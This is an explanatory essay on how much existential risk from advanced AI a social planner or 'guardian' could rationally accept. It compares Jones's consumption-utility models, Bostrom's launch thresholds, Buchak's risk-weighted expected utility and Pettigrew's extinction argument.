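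In this model, a planner with log utility can accept a higher total risk when the yearly risk is lower. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, this planner would run AI for 940 years, with a total risk of 61%, because the value of a year of life rises so slowly that more growth keeps seeming worthwhile. With γ = 2, the planner would run the same AI for about 27 years, with a total risk of 2.6%, and the total risk would not exceed about 5.4% at any yearly risk.

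### The threshold for a single gamble

Jones's richer model is closer to the standard gamble. A planner either never adopts the AI, in which case consumption grows by 2% a year, or adopts it and immediately faces a one-time probability of extinction. If humanity survives, consumption grows by 10% a year or, in an extreme case that Jones calls a singularity, becomes infinite at once. The planner adds up the utility of everyone who is ever alive and discounts the future. If U₀ is this total without AI and U₁ the total after a successful launch, the cutoff is

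δ\* = 1 − U₀/U₁.

This is the expected-value formula 1 − 1/G, where G is U₁/U₀, so Jones's planner is risk-neutral about total welfare. Curvature in the utility function lowers the threshold because it limits how much welfare extra consumption can add, which makes G smaller.

We can calculate the singularity cutoff by hand. Jones's discount, birth and death rates imply that the weight on future welfare falls 2% a year, so a constant yearly utility adds up to 1/0.02 = 50 times that utility. For γ = 2, yearly utility is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and 7 with infinite consumption.

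- With the singularity, total welfare is 7 × 50 = 350.
- Without it, utility falls short of 7 by 1/c. This shortfall starts at 1 and shrinks by 2% a year as consumption grows. With the 2% discount, it adds up to 1/0.04 = 25, so total welfare is 325.
- The cutoff is 1 − 325/350 = 7.1%.

For γ = 3, yearly utility is 6.5 − 1/(2c²). With the singularity, total discounted utility is 6.5 × 50 = 325. Without it, yearly utility starts 0.5 lower, and this shortfall shrinks by 4% a year. Discounted at 2% a year, the shortfall totals 0.5/0.06 = 8.33, so the existential risk cutoff is 8.33/325 = 2.6%.

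Jones's general formula gives the same results. If g₀ is the growth rate without AI and r is the 2% yearly loss of weight, then

δ\* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g₀/r).

The left-hand fraction is the gap between today's utility and the ceiling, as a share of the ceiling. The right-hand fraction is the share of that gap that would remain after ordinary growth. Their product is 1/7 × 1/2 = 1/14 for γ = 2 and 1/13 × 1/3 = 1/39 for γ = 3.

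Jones's full set of cutoffs includes cases in which the AI also halves the death rate:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Singularity | Singularity, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

For γ = 2, infinite wealth justifies only slightly more risk than 10% growth does. For γ of 1 or less, infinite wealth justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that result "unappealing" and notes that a large economics literature uses γ above 1. A guardian relying on his figures should notice that they rest on a strong assumption. With γ = 2 and v = 6, the average American already has 6/7 of the utility that infinite consumption could provide, and anyone who accepts this should refuse most gambles for wealth.

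Most people are poorer than the average American, so they are further from the utility ceiling. With γ = 2, someone who consumes $20,000 a year has a utility of 5 out of 7, and their singularity cutoff is 14.3%, compared with 7.1% for the average American. Jones makes the general point that poorer people would be more willing to risk their lives for higher living standards.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar result in a model where extinction risk builds up as consumption rises. Their planner tolerates very little risk when curvature is above 1, however much AI speeds up growth. At 1 or below, the planner tolerates much more, and the amount depends heavily on the growth rate. This confirms that curvature matters most, but gives little independent support for Jones's low cutoffs, because both results assume that utility from consumption has a ceiling.

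### Why longer lives escape the ceiling

In Jones's model, longer life changes the threshold far more than wealth does. Cutting the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year extends life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With 10% growth and γ = 3, this raises the threshold from 1.9% to 26.5%.

Extra consumption can only raise the utility of each year of life toward its ceiling, but a lower death rate adds whole years of utility. If the death rate halves and nothing else changes, the weight on future welfare falls by 1.5% a year instead of 2%. Total welfare is then a third higher at any level of consumption, so G is 1.33 and the threshold is 25%, regardless of the utility function's curvature. In his slides on AI safety spending, Jones writes that "We do not need a 4th flat screen TV or a 3rd iphone" and that people need more years to enjoy the high living standards they already have.

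Jones says that death rates and existential risk are "in the same units". For an individual, dying of cancer and dying in an AI catastrophe are both deaths, and only the total probability matters. He acknowledges that many people regard a 10% chance of extinction as worse than the death of 10% of the population, a view that would lower his cutoffs.

The economist Tom Houlden (2024) makes the same point about population in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*. If the AI increases the population by n per year while it runs, the stopping condition in the simple model becomes v(c\*) = g/(δ − n). Population growth of 1% a year cancels a yearly extinction risk of 1%, so the planner never has a reason to stop. At a 2% yearly risk, which made Jones's planner reject the AI, population growth of 1% gives the same stopping times as in the table above, but with twice the extinction risk each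 year. With log utility, the planner would run the AI for 40 years and accept a 55% chance of extinction.

Lower discounting, which gives future people more weight, lowers the cutoff if AI does not extend life and raises it if AI does. Without life extension, the singularity cutoff for γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1% when Jones reduces the discount rate so that welfare without AI loses 0.55% of its weight each year instead of 2%. The cutoff falls to zero as discounting disappears, because ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling anyway. A singularity would only bring them there sooner, while extinction would eliminate the whole future. This result depends on ordinary growth continuing. If consumption stagnated without AI, the cutoff for γ = 2 would be 14.3% at any discount rate.

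If the AI also halves the death rate, the weight on future welfare falls by only 0.05% a year instead of 0.55%. A constant utility is then worth 11 times as much, which raises the cutoff to about 1 − 1/11, or 91%. Most of this gain comes from people who do not exist yet, because Jones holds the birth rate constant, so the population grows faster forever when fewer people die. He also considers a case without permanent growth, in which the same number of people are born each year and live twice as long. The population doubles, and a planner who doesn't discount accepts a risk of up to 50%. He concludes that population growth isn't essential to his result. The 50% cutoff is still very high, but much of the difference between it and 91% comes from assuming that the population keeps growing.

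Even the 50% figure requires room for twice as many people. If food, energy or land limits how many people can be alive at once, longer lives mean fewer births, and the total number of years lived stays the same. A planner who counts all years equally then gains almost nothing from longer lives and has no reason to accept a higher risk for them. Extending life still matters greatly to the people who would otherwise die, so a guardian that serves existing people may accept a higher risk than one that adds up all welfare.

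One participant in the forum discussion *chad jones paper modeling ai and x risk vs growth* complained that the paper leaves out "the true arguments against extinction" and so overvalues options that risk it. The objection is fair for Jones's main table, which discounts the future by 2% a year, so that the whole future counts for only about 50 times as much as the current year. It applies less to his results with lower discounting, where giving more weight to future people raises the acceptable risk if those people also live longer.

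### Lowering the risk instead of accepting it

The guardian can use a cutoff to decide whether to take a gamble as it stands, but may also be able to make the gamble safer. In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks how much they should spend to reduce the danger. He notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If an average life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person.

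Jones also models how well spending reduces the risk. In his baseline case, AI carries a one-time 1% risk of extinction that arrives in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. With γ = 2 and no value placed on future generations, the planner should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. This lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the planner also cares about one future generation as large as the present one, the share rises to 29.5%.

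Because these inputs are guesses, Jones ran 10 million simulations, varying the size of the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the time available. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in about a third of the runs it was zero, mostly because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. He kept γ at 2 throughout, so the simulations don't show how the result depends on curvature.

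A guardian that only compared risks with a cutoff would miss these savings. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, the cutoff is 4.9%. An AI with a 1% risk is well below that, but the planner should still spend heavily to make it safer. The remaining 0.67% risk is acceptable because reducing it further would cost more than it is worth, which depends on both the price of safety and the planner's attitude to risk.

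A planner can also lower the risk by waiting. Houlden considers an AI that brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk, and a six-month pause that cuts this yearly risk by a twentieth or a tenth. In his calculations, the pause is worthwhile only when curvature is fairly low, and then only if the planner discounts little or the pause achieves the larger cut. This is probably partly because a planner with high curvature would run the AI only briefly, and so would benefit little from making it safer. The gain from the pause is at most 3.27% of the value of the future. Houlden also estimated the best length for a pause, but he later found an error in that code, and the corrected results include some worthwhile pauses that the original missed.

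Houlden's other change makes the planner more cautious. In Jones's simple model, consumption stops growing when the AI stops. Houlden lets it keep growing by 2% a year and spreads the risk over time. In the case that changes most, the best period for running the AI falls from 37 years to 15, and in some other cases the planner never switches it on. The right-hand fraction in the cutoff formula has the same effect, because AI is worth less risk if life would improve without it.

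### Curvature over years of life

Bostrom's 2026 paper, which gave the 97% cutoff for people who value every year equally, also includes a version in which each additional year is worth less than the last. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining lifespan or kills them immediately. He models this reluctance with CRRA utility over a person's total quality-adjusted life-years, which are years of life weighted by how good they are. Jones's utility function instead applies to consumption in a single year.

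Bostrom takes the curvature from health economics, where studies typically find that the utility of living for t years is proportional to t raised to a power between 0.65 and 0.85. This corresponds to γ between 0.15 and 0.35, and he uses 0.26 as his middle value. Since γ is below 1, utility has no upper limit, and immediate death has a utility of 0 without an added constant.

At Bostrom's 3% yearly discount rate, and if life is twice as good after a successful launch, a person's remaining life is worth about 18 discounted years without superintelligence and 65 with it, so G is about 3.6. If the choice is now or never, a risk-neutral person accepts a risk of up to 72%. This threshold falls to 61% with γ = 0.26 and to 56% with his high value of 0.35. Without discounting or any improvement in quality of life, γ = 0.26 lowers the threshold only from 97% to 93%.

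Curvature also has a modest effect when people can wait for safer AI. Suppose safety research reduces the risk by 10% a year. Bostrom's tables give these delays:

| Risk if launched today | Best delay, γ = 0 | Best delay, γ = 0.26 | Risk at launch, γ = 0 | Risk at launch, γ = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | 1.1 years | 20% | 18% |
| 50% | 6.7 years | 8.4 years | 25% | 21% |
| 80% | 11.1 years | 12.5 years | 25% | 21% |

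Bostrom says that risk aversion reduces the risk at launch "somewhat—but not dramatically", which is right for these values of γ. But these values may be too low for gambles that risk immediate death. With γ = 0.26, a person refuses Bostrom's coin flip but accepts up to a 40% chance of dying today to double their remaining lifespan. Many people would surely refuse that too. Someone who would accept at most a 10% chance has a γ of about 0.85, and their threshold for Bostrom's launch is about 18% instead of 61%.

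Bostrom also tested exponential utility, which has a ceiling. He matched its curvature at the size of the prize to that of the middle CRRA case, and the two gave broadly similar delays. This makes sense because, on the fitted curve, a person's remaining life today has only about 7% of the highest possible utility, so the ceiling allows risk thresholds of up to 93%.

The ceiling would be much lower if a life were complete at about seventy and later years added little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and finds that it would make the best launch date significantly later, because the young would risk losing a normal lifespan to gain centuries that count for little. He rejects the view because people probably form it by thinking of old age as it is now, with illness and loneliness, which successful rejuvenation would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in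 which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value staying alive, but it can't show how much someone would value their five-hundredth year.

### Which good the curve should measure

Jones and Bostrom both write the curvature as γ, but a value of γ is meaningful only for a particular good. Exchanging their values reverses both conclusions. With Bostrom's γ of 0.26, Jones's model makes 10% growth infinitely valuable, because utility grows faster than the planner discounts it, and any risk short of certainty is acceptable. With Jones's γ of 2, Bostrom's model makes immediate death infinitely bad, so nobody should accept any chance of it. The table applies both values to three goods.

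| What utility measures | Gamble | Threshold, γ = 0.26 | Threshold, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's yearly consumption | Jones's singularity | 100% | 7.1% |
| One person's discounted years of life | Bostrom's launch | 61% | 0% |
| Value of the whole future | Doubling it | 40% | 0% |

The zeros arise because Bostrom's function, unlike Jones's, has no added constant for being alive. With one, the thresholds in the bottom two rows for γ = 2 could be anywhere between 0 and 100%, depending on how far the present is below the ceiling.

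The case for diminishing value is strongest for consumption. Extra money does less for people who already have a lot, and economists can estimate how much less from what people pay, earn and risk. A guardian that ignored this would overvalue wealth. But however quickly the value of extra consumption diminishes, a guardian can still accept large risks for more people or longer lives, because those gains don't consist of extra consumption. Wealth may also be the wrong measure of what a guardian could offer. With γ = 2 and v = 6, infinite consumption makes a year of life at most a sixth better, while Bostrom assumes that superintelligence could make it twice as good, partly through restored health. Both assumptions can hold only if much of that improvement is something people can't get more of today by spending more.

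The idea that years of life have diminishing value has some support, but only within a single life. Someone can reasonably value their thousandth year less than their fortieth, but that is no reason to value a stranger's fortieth year less because other people have already lived a long time. A guardian that applies diminishing value to each person's years separately and then adds up the results is risk-averse about extending existing lives but risk-neutral about the number of lives. It would accept a gamble with a 49% chance of extinction if winning would double the number of equally good future lives.

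Only curvature over the value of the whole future limits the risk that a guardian accepts for every kind of gain. But we have no evidence for estimating this curvature, because nobody has ever made such a choice. It also has odd implications if we read it as a statement about value. To never accept more than a 10% risk, the guardian must assign the future without the gamble at least 90% of the utility of the best possible future. That is plausible if the gamble offers more consumption for people who are already rich. It is hard to believe if the gamble offers a thousand times as many good lives, unless additional good lives eventually become almost worthless.

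A defender could reply that the 90% reflects only caution about losing everything. This is pure risk aversion in Beckstead and Thomas's sense, and it faces Wilkinson's Egyptology Objection. The defender would also be conceding that diminishing value isn't the real reason for the caution. Expected-utility theory has only probabilities and utilities, and the role of probabilities is fixed, so the guardian still has to express its caution through the utilities it gives to outcomes.

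## Risk-weighted expected utility

Under expected-utility theory, a guardian that dreads losing everything can express this only by assigning little extra utility to a better future. The philosopher Lara Buchak separates attitudes to risk from the utilities of outcomes in *Risk and Tradeoffs*. In her theory, risk-weighted expected utility (REU), an agent has probabilities, utilities and a risk function, r, which determines how much a given chance of something better counts.

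### The formula

Suppose a gamble yields a good outcome x₂ with probability p and otherwise a worse outcome x₁. Its value to the agent is

REU = u(x₁) + r(p) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)].

The first term is the utility that the agent gets even if things go badly. The bracketed term is the extra utility if they go well. Expected-utility theory multiplies this extra utility by its probability p, and Buchak multiplies it by r(p).

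With more than two outcomes, the agent ranks them from worst to best and climbs one step at a time:

REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(p₃)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

Here p₂ is the probability of doing at least as well as x₂, p₃ the probability of doing at least as well as x₃, and so on. For example, a gamble might pay $1 with probability ½, $2 with probability ¼ and $4 with probability ¼. The agent is sure of $1, with a ½ chance of at least $1 more and a ¼ chance of a further $2. If r(p) = p² and utility is proportional to money, the gamble is worth 1 + ¼ × 1 + 1/16 × 2, or about $1.38, compared with its expected value of $2.

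The risk function runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never decreases. If r(p) = p, the agent maximizes expected utility. If r is convex, meaning that it gets steeper as p rises, the agent is risk-avoidant and gives worse outcomes more weight than their probability. At the extreme, r is zero for every probability below 1, and the agent follows maximin, judging each gamble only by its worst possible outcome.

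An agent with the risk function p² values a gamble at the average of the worse result from two independent tries. A coin toss for $100 or nothing is worth $25 to them, because the worse of two tries pays $100 only when both succeed, which happens a quarter of the time. With p³, the agent uses the worst of three tries.

### The Allais choices

The best-known evidence that people weight risk in this way comes from two choices posed by the economist Maurice Allais. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, presents them using a lottery in which one of 100 numbered tickets is drawn at random.

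| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of $5 million | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| 11% chance of $1 million | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Probably $1 million, possibly $5 million or nothing | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| $1 million for certain | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

People first choose between the top two gambles, and most prefer the 10% chance of $5 million. They then choose between the bottom two, and most prefer the certain $1 million. Both preferences seem sensible. In the first choice, the agent will probably get nothing either way and may as well go for the larger prize. In the second, choosing the riskier gamble would mean giving up a guaranteed fortune.

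No utility function fits both preferences. If the utility of $0 is set at 0, the first preference requires that 0.10 × u($5 million) > 0.11 × u($1 million). The second requires that u($1 million) > 0.89 × u($1 million) + 0.10 × u($5 million), which simplifies to 0.11 × u($1 million) > 0.10 × u($5 million) and so contradicts the first.

A risk function removes the contradiction. Suppose that r(p) = p² and that $5 million has a utility of 2 and $1 million a utility of 1.

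- The 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, and the 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.0121, so the agent prefers the larger prize.
- The third gamble is worth 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901, and the certain $1 million is worth 1, so the agent prefers the certain $1 million.

Buchak shows that people with the common preferences must have a risk function for which r(0.11) − r(0.10) is less than 1 − r(0.99). One more percentage point of probability must matter more to them when it raises a 99% chance to certainty than when it raises a 10% chance to 11%. If r(p) = p², it matters about nine times as much.

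### Risk weighting and diminishing value

Buchak describes two people who both prefer $50 to a coin toss for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob enjoys the second $50 as much as the first but would rather be sure of something than risk getting nothing. Expected-utility theory has to explain both preferences by assuming that each extra dollar is worth less to them. Buchak's theory can represent Alice with a concave utility function and Bob with a convex risk function.

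Explaining aversion to small bets by diminishing marginal utility has strange consequences. Matthew Rabin proved that if an expected-utility maximizer would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 however rich they were, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum. A risk-weighted agent with r(0.5) = 0.45 and utility proportional to money also refuses the small bet, which is worth −100 + 0.45 × 210, or −$5.50. But that agent accepts the larger bet if the gain is more than about $1,222.

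Risk weighting also avoids the Egyptology Objection, since past value makes no difference to the agent's choices. If utility is proportional to value, adding a fixed amount to every outcome adds the same amount to the REU of every gamble, so the ranking stays the same. Multiplying every outcome by a positive number doesn't change the ranking either. An agent with a risk function can therefore be cautious while satisfying both Background Independence and Scale Independence. This is possible because Buchak's agent gives up independence, one of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. A cautious agent that obeys all four can't satisfy both conditions.

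### The threshold for the standard gamble

From here on, utility is proportional to value, so all the caution comes from the risk function. In the standard gamble with no baseline risk, refusing is worth 1 and accepting has an REU of r(1 − δ) × G, so the guardian accepts if

r(1 − δ) ≥ 1/G.

With r(p) = p, risk-weighted expected utility reduces to the expected-value rule. With r(p) = pᵏ, the one-off threshold is δ\* = 1 − G^(−1/k). If k is 2, the guardian accepts the gamble only if the expected-value rule would accept it even if humanity had to survive it twice.

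The largest reasonable k is a matter of judgement. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, suggests that it is not unreasonable to care five times as much about the worse half of the possibilities as about the better half, but that this is close to the limit. She calls the number very speculative and says that most people are far less cautious. Mogensen translates it into r(0.5) = 1/6, which gives the better half a weight of 1/6 and the worse half 5/6. For the power function, this means a k of about 2.58.

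The thresholds below come from putting the standard gamble into Buchak's formula; they are not her own figures. Two rows use prizes from earlier sections: Jones's singularity with a curvature of 2, and Bostrom's now-or-never launch of superintelligence for people who value every year of life equally.

| G | r(p) = p | r(p) = p² | r(0.5) = 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.077 (Jones's singularity) | 7.1% | 3.6% | 2.8% |
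| 2 | 50% | 29% | 24% |
| 10 | 90% | 68% | 59% |
| 35 (Bostrom's launch) | 97% | 83% | 75% |
| 100 | 99% | 90% | 83% |

For small gains, risk weighting divides the threshold by roughly k, so a guardian at Buchak's limit accepts about 39% of the risk that an expected-value maximizer would. This can change a decision, as in one of Buchak's climate examples. Strict limits on emissions leave a 1% chance of disaster, while unlimited emissions raise the chance to 5% but make life a little better if there is no disaster. For the future people who would suffer the disaster, this is a standard gamble with G = 1.05 and a baseline risk of 1%. An expected-value maximizer accepts a risk of up to 5.7%, so it allows unlimited emissions. With r(p) = p^2.5, the threshold is 2.9%, so the guardian limits emissions.

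The guardian still accepts high risks for vast gains, and this doesn't depend on using a power function. If an even chance has a weight of 1/6, an even chance of a future worth 6 is as good as the present future, so the guardian accepts a 50% risk of extinction for any gain larger than sixfold. Even a guardian who cares 99 times as much about the worse half of the possibilities as about the better half accepts a 50% risk when G is more than 100. Reasonable risk weighting therefore can't produce a low threshold for every gamble. The guardian also needs a reason to think that vast gains are rare, such as a ceiling on the value of consumption.

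All of these thresholds assume that catastrophe is the worst possible outcome. A future full of suffering could be worse, and the philosopher Richard Pettigrew has used a risk-avoidant version of Buchak's theory to argue that, given this possibility, humanity should prefer extinction. A later section examines his argument.

### Functions that are steep near certainty

A power function may misrepresent someone who cares little whether humanity's chance of survival is 40% or 50% but cares greatly whether it is 99.9% or 100%. Such a person has a risk function that is nearly straight for most of its length and rises very steeply at the end. One example is

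r(p) = (p + 2p¹⁰⁰⁰)/3.

This function satisfies Buchak's limit, since r(0.5) is 1/6. But it gives two-thirds of the total weight to the worst 1% of possibilities, whereas p^2.5 gives them 2.5%. Buchak would probably call the two-thirds weight unreasonable, although her limit covers only how weight is split between the better and worse halves of the possibilities.

| G | δ\* with no baseline risk | δ\* with b = 0.1% | δ\* with b = 1% |
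|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14% | 13% | 50.5% |
| 10 | 70% | 83% | 90% |
| 100 | 97% | 98% | 99% |

If refusing is perfectly safe, this guardian would accept a risk of only about one in 700 to double the future. But it would accept a risk of up to 70% for a tenfold gain, compared with 59% for a guardian with the power function. Its function puts so much weight on the last fraction of a percentage point that it must be flatter elsewhere, so the guardian cares less about the difference between a 30% and a 40% chance of survival.

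The strictness also disappears once there is a baseline risk. A guardian that already faces a 1% chance of catastrophe has no certainty to protect, and its threshold for doubling the future is 50.5%, the same as under expected value. A small unavoidable risk could therefore make such a guardian reckless. Refusing is never perfectly safe, so the middle and right-hand columns are more realistic than the left-hand one.

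A guardian could have low thresholds for vast gains if its risk function were extreme enough. To have a threshold of 1% when G is 100, it needs r(0.99) = 0.01, which means giving 99% of the weight to the worst 1% of possibilities. To refuse every risk above 1%, however large the gain, it must give no weight to any chance below 99%, so it would treat a 98% chance of a wonderful future as worthless. If the baseline risk rose above 2%, the guardian would be indifferent between refusing and accepting an even larger risk, because it would value both at 0.

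At any baseline risk above zero, every option might end in catastrophe, so all options have the same worst outcome and maximin can't recommend one over another. Buchak rejects maximin because it gives no weight to venturesomeness, by which she means making sure that good possibilities are very good. She also thinks people can be too cautious in ordinary decisions. For example, she considers it unreasonable to choose law school if you have a 98% chance of becoming a successful musician and would find that ten times as good as being a lawyer.

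### Dropping the independence axiom

Under the independence axiom, whatever two gambles have in common shouldn't affect which one an agent prefers, and the common Allais preferences violate this. Tickets 1–89 pay the same in both gambles of each pair, and the two choices are identical on the other eleven tickets. Defenders of independence conclude that people who choose differently in the two cases are making a mistake.

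Buchak replies that an agent can reasonably care about a gamble as a whole, including whether it guarantees something good. Whether the $1 million is guaranteed depends on what tickets 1–89 pay, so the agent has a reason to consider that column. This position is coherent, but it assumes that guarantees matter in themselves, which is the point in dispute.

Other theorists try to keep both the preferences and the axiom by describing the outcomes more fully. Mogensen traces this idea to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. Someone who draws ticket 100 after turning down a guaranteed $1 million gets $0 and bitter regret, so the $0 in that gamble is a worse outcome than the $0 in the others. Even if this works for lotteries, regret can't explain caution about extinction, since nobody would be left to feel it.

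A guardian whose preferences violate the independence axiom faces a practical difficulty when making choices in sequence. Suppose that r(p) = p² and that a research programme has a 50% chance of producing a powerful technology and a 50% chance of changing nothing. Using the technology brings a 28% chance of extinction and a 72% chance of doubling the value of the future.

1. If the technology exists, the guardian will use it, because 0.72² × 2 is about 1.04, which is more than 1.
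2. Before the research, the whole plan has a 14% chance of extinction, a 50% chance of the present future and a 36% chance of a doubled one. Its REU is 0.86² + 0.36², or about 0.87, so the guardian prefers to have no research.

The guardian therefore forbids research into a technology that it would approve if someone else had already developed it. It would give up as much as 13% of the value of the future to avoid having the choice. An expected-utility maximizer never does this, since an additional option later can't make its plans worse.

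Decision theorists suggest different ways for such an agent to plan. Under resolute choice, the guardian picks the best overall plan and sticks to it, so it would permit the research but never use the technology. Once the technology exists, however, the guardian must act against the preference it has at that point. Under sophisticated choice, the guardian predicts what it will later do and plans around that, so it forbids the research and loses any harmless benefits the research might have had.

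Stefánsson, in *Longtermism and social risk-taking*, notes that some people find it irrational to act against one's current preference. But he points out that societies often bind their future decisions, for example through constitutions and through laws that stop politicians from setting interest rates. A guardian able to bind itself in the same way could choose resolutely. This makes the inconsistency less damaging, though the guardian would have to keep following a plan it no longer thinks best.

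### The long-run argument

Another objection is that risk weighting makes hardly any difference in practice. Stefánsson considers a gamble with an even chance of gaining 2 units of wellbeing or losing 1. With r(p) = p², one gamble is worth −1 + ¼ × 3 = −0.25, so the planner refuses it. Two independent gambles are worth −0.125 together, but three are worth about +0.09, so the planner accepts all three. As the number of gambles grows, the average result gets closer to the expected value, so risk aversion matters less.

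Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* builds a general argument on this effect. A disease control official can either save 400 of 1,000 infected people for certain or take an even chance of saving all of them or nobody. Many people would choose to save the 400. But if officials face 100 independent cases like this, always taking the risk has only about a 2.8% chance of failing to save more people than always choosing the certain option. Zhao argues that in any long series of independent decisions, identical or not, everyone who isn't extraordinarily risk-averse would prefer to always choose the option with the highest expected value. He concludes that we should judge each decision as part of such a series, and so ignore risk even in decisions that we face only once.

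Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, poses a dilemma for Buchak's theory. If rational agents judge whole courses of action, the theory recommends approximately the same choices as expected-utility theory and so offers no real alternative to it. If they may judge choices one at a time or group them as they like, the theory no longer describes a steady attitude to risk, since an agent may accept or refuse the same gamble depending on how they group it with other choices.

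The argument works only if the agent can commit to the whole series of gambles. Stefánsson's planner would refuse the last gamble taken alone. Expecting this, the planner also evaluates the second-last gamble on its own and refuses it, and so on back to the first. Resolute choice solves the problem, as in the research example.

Stefánsson also has a version of the argument that requires no commitment. The planner faces an uncertain future whatever it decides, and the small gamble adds almost nothing to that uncertainty. In his example, total wellbeing will probably be about 100 but could be anywhere from −5 to 205. With r(p) = p², that future is worth 62.03 without the gamble and 62.27 with it, so the planner accepts.

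Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, proves that if the risk function has no jumps and one option has a strictly higher expected value, an agent prefers that option when the choice is repeated enough times. The number of repetitions needed may be very large. In his main example, one donation cures one person of blindness for certain, and another has a one in 100 chance of curing 101 people. Wilkinson reports that an agent with r(p) = p² prefers the risky charity if they donate at least 11 times, but this is a mistake. After 11 donations, there is about a 90% chance that the risky charity has cured nobody, and the formula values those donations at about 1.1 cures, compared with 11 for the safe charity. The agent switches after roughly 320,000 donations, because the risky charity's expected advantage is only 1%.

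The corrected figure supports Wilkinson's conclusion that risk aversion can persist over a long series of decisions. He also shows that, however many decisions come later, some stakes are high enough to make the agent depart from expected value. His examples include a political leader deciding whether to start a war. Zhao accepts an exception of this kind, since his principle covers only "well-behaved" series, in which no single decision's stakes far outweigh all the others. Buchak likewise thinks that attitudes to risk matter most for unrepeatable, high-stakes gambles.

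### Why extinction breaks the argument

The long-run argument works only if later gains can make up for losses. After an existential catastrophe there are no later gains, and people can't enjoy the earlier ones either. Stefánsson says his arguments do not apply to gambles that risk extinction.

We can see the difference by applying the risk function p² to both his gamble and Cowen's double-or-nothing game, which has a 51% chance of survival in each round.

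| Rounds | Gain 2 or lose 1: REU per round (refusing = 0) | Double or nothing: REU of all rounds (refusing = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.0015 |
| 100 | 0.42 | 4 × 10⁻²⁹ |

In the middle column, the value per round rises toward the expected value of 0.5. In the right-hand column, each round multiplies the REU by 0.52, although the expected value of the game keeps rising. Repetition makes small gambles safer but the extinction game more dangerous, because humanity has to win every round.

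For power functions, the threshold per round is the same however many doublings are offered as a package. A guardian with r(p) = p² accepts up to a 29% risk per round for one doubling or for a hundred. With no baseline risk, the steep function from the previous table gives a threshold of 0.14% for one doubling but 44% per round for a package of ten. The threshold rises because the package offers a future worth 1,024, and this function allows high risks for very large prizes. The risks don't average out, since ten rounds at 44% carry a 99.7% chance of extinction.

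Looking further ahead can make a planner more cautious about extinction. Suppose a planner with r(p) = p² expects to take a hundred of Stefánsson's small gambles, together worth about 41.5 units. It can now accept or refuse an even chance of either gaining 2 more units or going extinct and losing the whole series. Accepting is worth only about 10.9 units, so it refuses. Stefánsson notes more generally that a planner who expects to face only a couple more small gambles might accept, because it has so little to lose.

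A risk-avoidant guardian following a single rule would therefore be close to risk-neutral about ordinary policies, such as changes in taxation or medical screening, because it makes many of them and most failures are reversible. It would remain cautious about anything that could cause an existential catastrophe.

The long-run argument might still apply to extinction if the series of gambles extends beyond humanity. Zhao suggests that we could judge a decision as part of all the decisions that agents collectively face. If many civilizations each take independent gambles, some will survive, and the total value across all of them will be close to its expected value. Uncertainty about how much value exists elsewhere has a similar effect. Suppose the guardian thinks the value elsewhere is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 100 times the value of the present human future. With r(p) =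 p², the highest extinction risk it would accept to double humanity's future rises from 29% to 49.5%, because human extinction would barely change the spread of the total.

So risk weighting escapes the Egyptology Objection only when the guardian knows how much value lies outside its control. If the guardian is uncertain, the value in distant galaxies affects its decision again. A defender of caution can reply that the guardian's task is to protect humanity, so it should weigh only humanity's prospects, just as a surgeon doesn't take greater risks with one patient because patients in other hospitals will probably recover. The guardian would then care about humanity in particular, and not only about the total value in the universe.

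## When extinction is not the worst outcome

In the standard gamble, existential catastrophe is worth 0 and every other outcome is worth more. That is reasonable if the catastrophe is extinction. But the definition of existential catastrophe also covers a permanent dystopia, in which billions of people might have lives worse than never existing. If such a future is possible, extinction is not the worst outcome, and risk aversion may even be a reason to prefer extinction to the risk of dystopia.

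In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) uses the possibility of outcomes worse than extinction to challenge longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are those that secure a long and good future. Longtermists usually argue that preventing extinction has a very high expected value. Pettigrew accepts their account of value, replaces expected value with Buchak's theory, and finds that a moderately cautious person should try to hasten extinction. He doesn't advise anyone to do this, and in the version published in 2024 he says the conclusion must be wrong, though he can't find the mistake.

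### Four futures and three options

Pettigrew measures the value of a future as its total pleasure minus its total pain. One unit is a year of human life lived with extraordinary pleasure.

| Future | What happens | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long happy | Ten billion people at a time live wonderful lives for a billion years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
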